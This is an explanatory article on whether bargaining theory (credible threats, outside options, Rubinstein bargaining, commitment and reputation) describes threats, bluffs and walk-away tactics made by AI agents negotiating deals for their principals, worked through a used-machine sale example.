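# Threats by AI agents in negotiation and whether bargaining theory describes them

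## What makes a threat credible

A threat in negotiation is a statement that the speaker will do something the other side dislikes unless the other side concedes. For example, a tenant tells her landlord that she will move out unless he lowers the rent, or a supplier tells a customer that it will sue unless the customer pays an overdue invoice. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so a sensible target asks whether the threatener would really do it. Economists and game theorists have studied that question since the 1950s as part of bargaining theory, which is about how two parties divide a gain.

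AI agents now make the credibility of threats a practical question for software. An AI agent is a language model with instructions and tools that negotiates or acts for someone without approval of each step. Its principal is the person or firm that gains or loses from the result. Economists use these terms similarly. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), for example, describe AI agents as software that can search, negotiate and transact on behalf of human principals.

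AI agents already negotiate real deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began renegotiating supplier contracts through Pactum's software in 2022, because its human negotiators could not have dealt with those suppliers one by one. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale, and the terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Deployments differ in how much the software may settle alone. At Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, whereas in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market among the company's employees, agents sold real belongings with no human sign-off. Since November 2026 firms can also authorise agents in advance to buy software on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, according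 to Shao's *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026), though those agents do not negotiate. When an agent negotiates with full authority, its offers and acceptances directly determine the contract terms and the principal's gain, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, and it repeats any systematic error with every supplier.

### Threats, warnings, promises and bluffs

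Suppose two AI agents are negotiating the sale of a used machine worth 10,000 to the buyer's principal and 6,000 to the seller's. A sale creates a surplus of 4,000, which the price divides between the two sides. At 8,000 each side gains 2,000, while at 9,000 the seller's side gains 3,000 and the buyer's 1,000. Any price between 6,000 and 10,000 leaves both sides better off than no sale, which is why the price is hard to settle. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "there is no resting place" in such a range, because at any point at least one party would have given more ground to save the deal, and the other party knows it.

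These figures assume that neither side has anyone else to trade with. A party's outside option is the best result it can get by leaving the negotiation. Negotiation textbooks call this the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). If a second buyer offers 8,500 for the machine, the seller's outside option rises from 6,000, the value of keeping the machine, to 8,500. Outside options affect behavior even when nobody mentions them. Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT, said in an MIT Sloan article that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly.

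Having an outside option is different from threatening to use it. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) makes this distinction when it sorts the private notes of bargaining language models. It counts an agent as making a threat when the agent plans to use a breakdown as leverage against its opponent, but not when it merely prepares for one.

Schelling (1980) also distinguished threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have every reason to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat in Schelling's narrow sense, because he would prefer not to shoot when the moment came. In ordinary speech, both are called threats. The ordinary usage is more convenient for negotiation, because the target often cannot tell which of the two it has heard,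 and its main difficulty is finding out.

A promise binds the speaker to do something the other side welcomes. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence* (2014), distinguish the two by when they burden the speaker: a threat does so when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds. Promises also have a credibility problem, and Schelling found part of the solution in a corporation's legal right to be sued, without which it would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Most threats also contain a promise, usually unspoken. "Pay or I publish" means little unless it also means "pay and I won't", because a target that expects publication either way may as well keep its money.

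A bluff is a threat that the speaker would not carry out but hopes the target will believe. The seller's agent bluffs if it threatens to leave for a nonexistent buyer at 8,500, which is a lie about facts. Schelling noticed a stranger case, in which the facts are common knowledge. A buyer would pay 20, and the seller knows it, but the buyer declares that he will not go above 16. If the seller gives in, it is hard to say whether the buyer fooled him, because the buyer himself may not have known what he would have done if the seller had refused.

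A threatener can resolve that uncertainty through commitment, a step that prevents them from backing down or penalises them for it. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he only has to show the seller the bet to make his limit credible.

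### Reasoning back from the refusal

Suppose the seller's agent says its principal will scrap the machine unless the buyer pays 9,900. The buyer's agent must decide whether to believe the threat, and then either pay or hold out for 8,000.

If the buyer's agent refuses, the seller's side must choose between selling at 8,000 and destroying a machine worth 6,000 to it. The seller's side will sell, and the buyer's agent, anticipating this, refuses. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It starts with the last move, uses that answer to work out the move before it, and continues back to the first.

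The procedure matters because a cruder test fails to rule out the scrapping threat. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* contrasts games in which moves follow one another with a simpler model, in which each side picks a complete plan at the outset and cannot revise it. In the simpler model, suppose the seller's plan is "scrap if refused" and the buyer's is "pay 9,900". The buyer gains 100 by paying and nothing by refusing, while the seller loses nothing by its plan because it never has to carry it out. Neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone, which is what makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Yet the equilibrium depends entirely on the threat to scrap, which the seller would never carry out.

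Subgame perfection removes such cases. It requires each plan to be the best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players do not expect to reach. "Scrap if refused" fails this test at the point of refusal. *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Slantchev, 2014) bases this stricter notion on credible threats and promises. A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out once the target has refused. By then the threat has failed to win the concession, so the reason must be something other than the concession.

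### Two conditions

Two things can supply it. Carrying out the threat may bring a direct gain, *b*. It may also build a record, meaning what others can find out about how a party behaved in earlier dealings, and that record may be worth something in later negotiations; call its value *R*. Against them stands *c*, what carrying out the threat costs compared with backing down. The threatener carries it out if

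b + R ≥ c.

For the scrapping threat, *b* is zero and *c* is the 8,000 the seller's side forgoes, so a record of carrying out threats would have to be worth 8,000. It isn't worth that much to a firm selling one used machine. A commitment that penalizes backing down lowers *c* by reducing the cost of going ahead relative to backing down.

The target does its own arithmetic. Let *d* be the concession demanded, *h* the harm if the threatener goes ahead, and *q* the chance, as the target sees it, that it will. The target concedes if

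q × h ≥ d.

This assumes that the target weighs harms by their probability and that conceding removes the risk of harm. If the threatener might carry out the threat even after a concession, *q* should include only the extra risk from refusing.

The variable *q* links the two conditions. A target that knew *b*, *R* and *c* would set *q* at one or zero. Usually it has to guess at them, so bluffs can succeed and genuine threats can fail. This link also explains why a more severe threat may work less well. Schelling held that no threat is too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. In these terms, raising *h* helps the threatener until the accompanying rise in *c* lowers *q*.

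A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, though people often suppose otherwise. The conditions don't compare *h* with *c*, because the harm counts in the target's decision and the threatener's own loss counts in the threatener's. Schelling argued this against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, using the case of a man who threatens to blow his brains out over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If he has visibly arranged matters so that he must do it, he gets the toast, even though he would suffer more.

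A threat meant to extract a concession also needs a deadline, as Slantchev stresses, because the target could otherwise put off its answer indefinitely without ever refusing.

### Leaving, suing and publishing

People and AI agents often make three threats in negotiations: to leave, to sue, and to publish damaging claims (an "exposure threat"). Suppose the seller's agent uses each in turn to raise the machine's price from 8,000 to 9,000, so *d* is 1,000.

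Whether a threat to leave is credible depends on *b*, the gain from leaving. If a second buyer offers 8,500, the seller's side gains 2,500 by leaving, compared with 2,000 by selling at 8,000. It would therefore leave, and the threat is believable even without a track record. If the second buyer offers only 6,500, *b* falls to 500 and the same threat is a bluff.

Whether suing is worthwhile depends more often on *R*. Suppose the seller's firm also has a disputed claim for 1,500 against the buyer's firm, with an even chance of winning, and a lawsuit would cost each side 2,000 in fees. The claim is worth 750 on average, so the suit loses money unless a reputation for suing is worth at least 1,250. Schelling explained that an insurance company can threaten suit more effectively than a private motorist because the company has to protect its reputation for future accidents. If a claim is large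 and strong, suing is profitable even without any gain in reputation, so the threat to sue is a warning in Schelling's sense.

A threat to publish can be credible because *c*, the cost of carrying it out, can be very low, even though publishing seldom earns the publisher anything once the target has refused. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Carrying out the threat would waste only $100, so a very modest record is enough to make it credible. Suppose that similar ads would cost 100 and lose the buyer's firm 5,000 in trade.

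| Threat by the seller's agent | b | c | R needed | h | q at which the buyer's side concedes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for a buyer at 8,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | none | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Sue over the disputed 1,500 | 750 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 2,750 | 0.36 |
| Publish negative ads | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.20 |

Exposure threats have an advantage in the last column mainly because of how much harm is at stake, and credibility has little to do with it. The buyer's side should pay even if it thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing will happen. Different numbers would change the ranking, and a risk of liability for false claims would raise *c*.

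### Principal, agent and model

So far "the seller's side" has meant one party, but with AI agents it covers at least three things: the principal, who owns the machine; the deployed agent, which negotiates with its own instructions, tools and perhaps an account in its own name; and the language model the agent runs on, which may also run thousands of other agents, including the buyer's. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues organised, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic instead had different models represent the same person in parallel runs of its market.

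The agent that makes or responds to a threat may not be the party that bears the consequences. The gains and costs of carrying out a threat fall mostly on the threatening agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for. The principal pays for the ads and the lawyers, and it would also be the plaintiff in a lawsuit, since an AI agent cannot sue in its own name. The harm falls on the target's principal. In the example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the ads hurt Bob's business, but Bob's agent decides whether to give in. The threatening agent likewise decides based on its instructions. If those mention only the price of this machine, the agent may not consider the value of the firm's record, however much the firm would care about it.

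*R* is the hardest to assign, because a record may attach to the principal's name, to the agent's account, or to the model, if people learn how that model responds to refusal. Schelling thought that handing a negotiation to an agent could strengthen a threat in two ways. The agent may carry instructions that it visibly cannot change, which a program can do at least as well as a messenger. Or, like the insurance company, it may have a reputation of its own to protect. For the second, he wrote, "there must be continuity between the present and subsequent issues". An agent that a firm sets up for one purchase and then deletes has no later dealings in which to benefit from having kept its word.

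## Bargaining theory on threats to walk away

A threat to leave is credible without a track record when the party making it would do better by leaving than by staying, so an AI agent that exists for a single purchase can make one as convincingly as an established firm. How much the threat improves that party's deal depends on what the two sides would have agreed without it. Economists have worked out that agreement in two ways. John Nash started from properties that a reasonable agreement should have, and Ariel Rubinstein started from the offers people make to reach one.

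### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully aware of each other's tastes. He set four conditions on the deal they reach, without modelling how they haggle. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. The result should stay the same if deals they would not have chosen are ruled out, or if either side's satisfaction is measured in different units.

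The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, with each gain measured from what that party would have without a deal. In the sale of the used machine, a gain of x for the buyer leaves the seller a gain of 4,000 − x, and x(4,000 − x) is largest when x is 2,000. The equal split gives a product of 4 million, while gains of 3,000 and 1,000 give only 3 million.

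The proof starts with units in which the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then give the two sides more than 2 in total, since otherwise some mixture of that deal and the first would have a larger product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a bigger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, symmetry and efficiency select a gain of 1 each. Removing the extra deals doesn't change this solution, so it also solves the original problem.

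These gains are in satisfaction, which need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose the buyer's principal dislikes risk, so its satisfaction grows with the square root of its monetary gain. The product is then largest when the buyer gains about 1,333, and the price rises from 8,000 to 8,667. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) explains that the more cautious party is keener to avoid a breakdown, which the other side can exploit.

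Nash's formula includes each party's fallback but not whether the party would ever choose to take it. The credibility of a threat to leave depends on that choice, and predicting it requires a model of the moves in the negotiation.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In the game Rubinstein published in 1982, one side proposes a split and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but a gain that arrives one round later is worth only δ times as much, where the discount factor δ is less than one.

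Suppose both sides have the same δ, and let x be the share of the surplus that a proposer can expect. Whoever refuses an offer becomes the proposer a round later and can then expect x, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore has to offer δx, has no reason to offer more, and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ at 0.9, the proposer takes about 2,105 of the 4,000 and the other side 1,895. At 0.99 the advantage of going first almost disappears, and the split is 2,010 to 1,990.

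This derivation assumes that a proposer can expect the same share every time. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that does not need this assumption. Let M be the highest share that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the lowest. The other side never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. It always accepts anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that M − m is at most δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

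The result implies that most "final offers" are not credible. Suppose the seller's agent announces that it will take nothing below 9,900. The buyer's agent refuses and offers 7,895, a gain of 1,895 for the seller's side. If the seller's agent refuses, its side would gain 2,105 a round later, which is worth 1,895 now, so the agent has no reason to hold out. Binmore and colleagues call such announcements "mere bombast" unless the threatener would want to carry them out. This conclusion changes if the seller might be an obstinate type.

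When the two sides differ in patience, the more patient one gets more. Let r1 and r2 be the rates at which their gains lose value over time. As the interval between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and the first side's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2). If the seller is three times as impatient as the buyer, the buyer gets three quarters of the surplus, or 3,000 of the 4,000, and the price is 7,000. A party can also prepare so that it can wait longer. Muthoo mentions the year's worth of coal that Britain's Coal Board stockpiled under Margaret Thatcher before confronting the miners' union. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which, consistent with the theory, more patient buyers got lower prices.

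The exact split is sensitive to the form the cost of waiting takes. If each round costs the buyer a flat 10 and the seller a flat 11, the difference of 1 is enough to give the buyer all or almost all of the surplus. A buyer who proposes first takes all of it, and a seller who proposes first gets only 10.

### Two rules for alternatives

Suppose the buyer's principal could instead gain 1,500 by buying from another seller. Economists often used such an alternative as the fallback in Nash's formula. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) separated two reasons for reaching agreement, losses from delay and the risk that talks break down. The proper fallback depends on which reason applies.

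If delay is costly and leaving is voluntary, a party gets its outside option or what it would have got without one, whichever is larger. This is the outside-option principle. Suppose the buyer's side would get 2,000 without an alternative. If it has an alternative worth 1,500, its threat to leave is empty, because after a refusal it would still do better by continuing to bargain. If the alternative is worth 2,600, the buyer's side would leave rather than accept 2,000, so the seller's side has to match the 2,600. The seller's side need not offer more, because the buyer's side would not carry out a threat to leave 2,600 for an alternative worth the same, even if it demanded 3,000. In Muthoo's example, an employee who earns £65,001 cannot use a rival offer of £65,000 to get a raise.

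Now suppose that waiting is free but that each refusal carries a small chance, p, that the talks end for good without either side choosing to end them. Both fallbacks then count in full, because a side can end up with its fallback without choosing it. If the buyer's fallback is 1,500 and the seller's is zero, they bargain over the remaining 2,500. Rubinstein's reasoning applies to that remainder with 1 − p in place of δ, so the proposer takes 1/(2 − p) of it. As p shrinks, this share approaches half, which gives the split-the-difference rule, and the buyer's side ends up with 1,500 plus 1,250, or 2,750.

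| Buyer's alternative | Buyer's gain if leaving is voluntary | Buyer's gain if talks may break down by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 (price 8,000) | 2,000 (price 8,000) |
| Worth 1,500 | 2,000 (price 8,000) | 2,750 (price 7,250) |
| Worth 2,600 | 2,600 (price 7,400) | 3,300 (price 6,700) |

The gap can be much wider when a breakdown would do serious harm. Muthoo describes a thief, Jake, who has stolen $1 million and is bargaining with a corrupt policeman over a bribe. The policeman gains nothing by reporting him, so the threat to report is not credible and the bribe is $500,000, however severe the penalty. Elsewhere, Muthoo uses the chance arrival of an honest policeman as an example of breakdown. If arrest would cost Jake the money and a $400,000 fine, avoiding it is worth $1.4 million to the two together, and splitting that gain equally raises the bribe to $700,000. In these models,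 a terrible outcome helps the threatener only if it can happen without the threatener choosing it.

In many negotiations, talks can break down by chance and the gains also lose value over time. In the survey by Binmore and colleagues, the fallback a party receives after a chance breakdown is weighted by λ/(λ + r), where λ is the rate at which talks break down and r is the rate at which gains lose value. If the two rates are equal, half of the buyer's 1,500 fallback counts as its starting point, and the buyer's side gets 2,375. An option that a party can choose to leave for still sets only a minimum on what that party gets. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) found that the outside-option principle predicted laboratory deals well compared with the older practice of entering the option into Nash's formula.

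### When a party can leave, and for whom

The outside-option principle depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, a party can leave only after it has itself refused an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Shaked studied what happens if a party can also leave immediately after the other side refuses, as in markets where traders make quick deals by telephone. In the example, a buyer's agent with an alternative worth 2,600 could demand 3,500 and threaten to leave if refused. Binmore and colleagues report that such a threat is credible in some equilibria of Shaked's model and not in others. Whether leaving makes sense depends on what the buyer expects from staying, which the theory no longer determines. Shaked's model fits AI agents better than the standard one does, since software can close a session as soon as a refusal arrives.

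A second complication is that the alternative may itself be a negotiation. Suppose the seller's side has no firm offer of 8,500 but knows of a second buyer to whom the machine is worth 8,500. A sale to the first buyer creates a surplus of 4,000, and a sale to the second creates 2,500. How much the seller's side gains then depends on the procedure. If it announces a price to both buyers at once, competition between them gains it about 2,500. If it telephones one buyer at a time and can hang up only when its turn comes to make an offer, it gains about 2,000, as if the second buyer did not exist.

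*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) models a seller who chooses which buyer to bargain with in each round. The principle predicts a gain of 2,500 for the seller, but in the model the seller's gain can be anywhere between 2,000 and 4,000 when the players are patient. At the low end, everyone expects the seller to return to whichever buyer has just refused, so neither buyer fears losing the machine. At the high end, the first buyer accepts a poor offer because a refusal would set off a long, fruitless negotiation with the second. Two restrictions restore the principle's prediction. A buyer's refusal must not greatly raise that buyer's relative chance of trading, and the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. Both seem reasonable for a single sale, but they are assumptions about expectations and do not follow from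 the size of the surplus.

### Bluffing about an alternative

So far, each side has known the other's alternatives. Suppose instead that the buyer's agent says another seller has offered terms worth 2,600 to its principal, and the seller's side cannot check. Matching those terms would cost the seller's side 600 compared with a price of 8,000. Standing firm would cost it the whole 2,000 if the claim is true and the buyer leaves. By the target's condition, q × h ≥ d, the seller's side should concede if it thinks the claim is at least 30% likely to be true.

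The claim alone should not change that estimate, because a buyer with no alternative would also gain by making it. The seller's side has to rely on how often buyers in this position have such an alternative. If more than three in ten do, the seller's side concedes, and bluffers get the extra 600 along with honest buyers. If fewer do, it refuses to concede and honest buyers leave, even though both sides would have been better off with a price of 7,300 than with no deal.

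A written quote from the rival seller could show whether the buyer's threat is real. Without one, a buyer may have to prove its strength by doing something a bluffer would lose too much by copying, usually waiting. Muthoo regards strikes as costly delays that credibly convey what one side knows. Chang studied a seller who knows neither the buyer's valuation nor the buyer's outside option, and found that even the best procedure for the seller involves some delay, including when outside options arrive almost immediately. Theory offers few sharper predictions. Binmore and colleagues show that such games often have many equilibria, because the theory doesn't determine what a party should conclude from a move that it expected nobody to make.

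An AI agent's refusals show little about its principal's position, because even an agent with no alternative deal can refuse twenty offers in a few minutes and lose almost nothing. A week's silence would be more informative if the principal were buying a machine it needed that week.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of revealing its own limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested small models, since superseded, in a negotiation where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their reservation prices, the worst prices they could accept, early on. An agent that does this has little room left to bluff, and even a genuine alternative to the deal may get its principal no more than the minimum it could accept.

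### What the parameters mean for an AI agent

In Rubinstein's game, the discount factor δ represents both how a negotiator weighs delay and how much the negotiator actually loses from it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* separates the two. A round between AI agents takes seconds, but the principal's losses from delay depend on calendar time, including the time people take to approve a deal. The principal can write any level of patience into the agent's instructions.

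In the study's 9,840 negotiations, the stated discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. This is weaker support for Rubinstein than it sounds, because the researchers told both agents each side's discount factor and how it reduced their payoffs. The result shows that language models respond to a stated discount factor, which commercial systems such as Pactum's do not give their agents. When the researchers removed discounting, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and the differences between providers remained. Buyers running on Alibaba's Qwen models still took the largest shares and those on OpenAI's the smallest.

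More patience also did not always lead to a better result, although it does in Rubinstein's game. For principals whose true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better on average as buyers when their instructions stated a lower figure. As sellers, all nine did best when their instructions stated the true figure. A principal therefore cannot rely on the theory and assume that telling its agent to be as patient as possible will get the best result.

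Very fast bargaining creates a deeper problem because delay costs almost nothing. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting ten seconds for 4,000 costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Binmore and colleagues point out that if a round's delay costs less than the smallest unit of money, any division can be an equilibrium. They considered this case unusual for human bargainers, but it would be normal for AI agents that exchange offers in seconds. The software's rules may then affect the outcome more than the bargainers' patience does. If waiting is free and both sides know that talks end after ten rounds, then by backward induction whoever makes the tenth offer gets almost the whole surplus.

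The risk of breakdown may describe talks between AI agents better than impatience does. Sessions time out and software fails, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that at the speed of these talks, the discount factor is more naturally read as a chance of breakdown. That would favour the split-the-difference rule, under which even a modest alternative improves a party's terms. But a failed session counts as a breakdown in the theory only if it ends the principals' chance of a deal. If they can open another session a minute later, neither has to fall back on its alternative.

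AI agents make alternatives easier to find. A human buyer often has to interrupt one negotiation to look for another. In *On the Strategic Role of Outside Options in Bilateral Bargaining*, Muthoo (1995) modelled a bargainer who can leave a negotiation to search, and found that being allowed to return makes no difference to the outcome. An AI agent can search without leaving, by approaching fifty sellers at once. More buyers will then have good alternatives, so a buyer who claims to have one will be more believable, even when the claim is false.

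Having more potential partners does not always improve a negotiator's position. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) gives a formula for a patient seller's gain. With only one item to sell, the gain is either half the surplus available with the best buyer or all of the surplus available with the second best, whichever is larger. If those surpluses are 4,000 and 2,500, the seller gains 2,500. Forty more buyers, each offering a surplus below 2,500, would not increase that gain.

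The outside option also belongs to the principal, and the agent may not know that the other seller exists. If the principal tells it only to close a deal, it will bargain as though the option were worth zero. An agent that knows the option's value must still leave when the offer is worse, which some AI agents fail to do.

Nash's assumption of equal skill does not hold for agents that run on different models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that when leading models from two providers faced each other, swapping which one sold moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Rubinstein's precise division is also unreliable when nobody has given the agents a cost of delay. The central comparison in the outside-option principle still applies, because it concerns the principals' money. A buyer's principal that could gain 2,600 elsewhere should not accept 2,000, whoever or whatever negotiates for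 it. Its agent needs only the figure and an instruction to leave if the final offer is lower. Under the principle, the seller's side can also safely ignore an alternative worth 1,500, but only if it can count on the buyer's agent to stay when staying is worth more. An agent with badly written instructions might leave anyway.

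## Bargaining theory on commitment and reputation

A buyer's agent that walks out on a good deal because of badly written instructions costs its principal money. But if the seller's side knows about those instructions in advance, it has a reason to lower its price before the agent walks out, and the principal gains from the agent's inflexibility. Schelling built his account of bargaining power on cases like this. He wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a negotiator who cannot retreat leaves the other side to choose between conceding and losing the deal. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

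### Giving up the freedom to retreat

The buyer who bets $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house makes retreat expensive. A negotiator can also make retreat impossible. Suppose a board authorises its purchasing agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this gains nothing by asking for $17,000. Schelling thought union officials did something similar when they stirred up their members before wage talks, since leaders who would lose their positions by accepting $1.60 can credibly insist on $2. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models commitments in which a bargainer can concede but loses something by doing so. The two sides either agree at once on compatible demands, or make incompatible ones and concede at a loss after a delay.

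Commitments do not always hold. Schelling pointed out that in the house example, the third party to the bet collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer that person a modest sum to cancel the bet and then go on bargaining.

Both sides may also commit at the same time. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever says it first, with a price attached, wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. The instructions principals give AI agents resemble those letters, because principals write them before the talks and usually without seeing the other side's. If the buyer's principal sets a firm maximum of 7,000 for the machine and the seller's sets a firm minimum of 9,000, the agents cannot agree and the two firms lose the whole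 4,000 surplus.

### Binding threats in Nash's model

A party can also commit to a punishment without committing to a price. Nash added such threats to his bargaining solution in 1953, using a two-stage game. Each side first commits to an action it will take if there is no deal. The two sides then bargain, with the results of those actions as their fallbacks. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) later gave this game a firmer theoretical basis.

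Let S be the surplus, and let d1 and d2 be what the two sides end up with if they carry out their threats. When the sides can pass gains between them in money, Nash's rule gives each its fallback plus half of what remains:

u1 = d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S + d1 − d2)/2.

Without threats, each side gains 2,000 from the sale of the machine. Suppose the buyer's firm commits to running a campaign against the seller's firm if there is no deal. The campaign would cost the buyer 200 and the seller 3,000. The buyer's gain rises to (4,000 − 200 + 3,000)/2, or 3,400, and the seller's falls to 600. The two sides still make a deal, so the campaign never takes place, but the price drops from 8,000 to 6,600.

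Only the difference between d1 and d2 affects the split, so the buyer's side wants to maximize it and the seller's side wants to minimize it. If the seller's firm could commit to an action that would cost it 100 and the buyer 1,000, the fallbacks would be −1,200 and −3,100, and the buyer's gain would be 2,950. Each threat shifts the split in the threatener's favor by half the difference between the target's loss and the threatener's loss. A threat that hurts the threatener more therefore backfires in this model. Such a threat worked for the man who wanted the last slice of toast because he had committed himself to demanding the whole slice as well as to the punishment. In Nash's game, the sides commit only to the punishment and still share the gain from avoiding it.

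In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi explained that this branch of the theory assumes players can make "irrevocable threats". If the buyer's firm announces its campaign without being bound to carry it out, it would do better to keep the 200 once the seller's side has refused. Both fallbacks therefore return to zero, and the price to 8,000. The announcement is credible only if a record of carrying out threats is worth at least 200 to the firm.

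### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in the 1970s that backward induction can also rule out the seemingly obvious remedy of building a record. In his example, a chain store operates in, say, twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Fighting a rival with low prices costs the store more than sharing the town. Although one would expect the store to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest, backward induction implies that it will never fight. In the last town, there is nobody left to scare, so the store will share it and the rival will enter. A fight in the nineteenth town cannot change that, so the store has no reason to fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) pointed out the strange implication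 that a rival that had watched the store fight every earlier entrant would still be certain that the store would not fight the next one.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by assuming that rivals see a slight chance that the store gains from fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early, because sharing the market even once would prove that it is ordinary, and every later rival would enter.

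The effect is large because beliefs change quickly. In one of their examples, a rival enters only if it thinks a fight is at most 50% likely. If the store then fights, observers' estimate of the chance that it is the tough kind at least doubles. An estimate that starts at one in a thousand can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty, so at most ten rivals will risk entering, all near the end. With more than ten towns to go, every rival stays out, even though the store almost certainly dislikes fighting.

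Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by assuming that rivals suspect the store of following a simple rule, such as always fighting. This assumption fits AI agents well. A seller may find it hard to believe that a human purchasing manager would waste 200 after a threat has failed, but anyone can instruct an AI agent to carry out every threat that fails. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies higher costs, the more often its owner can use it.

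The store's record deters later rivals only because they see what it did earlier. If a firm's negotiations are confidential, the next seller learns nothing from a threat the firm carried out against an earlier one. Schelling made the requirement stricter. To stake a reputation on a demand, a negotiator needs an audience that learns both the opening demand and the final result, because otherwise retreating would not damage that reputation.

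### When both sides may be obstinate

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied two bargainers, each of whom may be obstinate, meaning that they never lower their demand. An ordinary bargainer can imitate an obstinate one by refusing to move. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, explains that neither side wants to show that it is ordinary, because doing so amounts to admitting defeat. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first.

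Suppose the two sides demand shares α1 and α2 of the surplus, which add up to more than 1. By conceding, side 1 gets 1 − α2. If it waits and side 2 concedes instead, it gets α1, an improvement of α1 + α2 − 1. Waiting costs side 1 its rate of impatience, r1, multiplied by the 1 − α2 that it could have had already. If side 2 concedes at a rate λ2, side 1 is indifferent between conceding and waiting when

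r1(1 − α2) = λ2(α1 + α2 − 1).

Ordinary bargainers on both sides have to be indifferent in this way for the contest to continue. If side 1 strictly preferred to concede, it would do so at once, and if it strictly preferred to wait, side 2 would have no reason to hold out. Solving for the rate, and writing j for whichever side is not i, gives

λi = rj(1 − αi)/(α1 + α2 − 1).

Suppose each side demands 60% of the 4,000, so the buyer's agent offers 7,600 for the machine and the seller's agent asks for 8,400. Delay costs each principal 10% of its gains a month. A side that concedes gets 1,600, so waiting a month costs it about 160. If the other side concedes first, it gets 2,400, which is 800 more. Each side must therefore concede at a rate of 20% a month to keep the other indifferent between waiting and conceding, since 20% of 800 is 160.

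Obstinate types never concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be one. If a side starts with a chance zi of being obstinate and concedes at the rate λi, the other side can be certain that it is obstinate after a time

Ti = −ln(zi)/λi.

Suppose the chance of being obstinate is 0.1 for the buyer's side and 0.01 for the seller's. The buyer's side would prove itself obstinate after 11.5 months and the seller's after 23. In equilibrium, both must do so at the same time. If the buyer's side did so first, an ordinary seller would give in at that moment. An ordinary buyer who foresaw this would stop conceding shortly beforehand, so this could not be an equilibrium.

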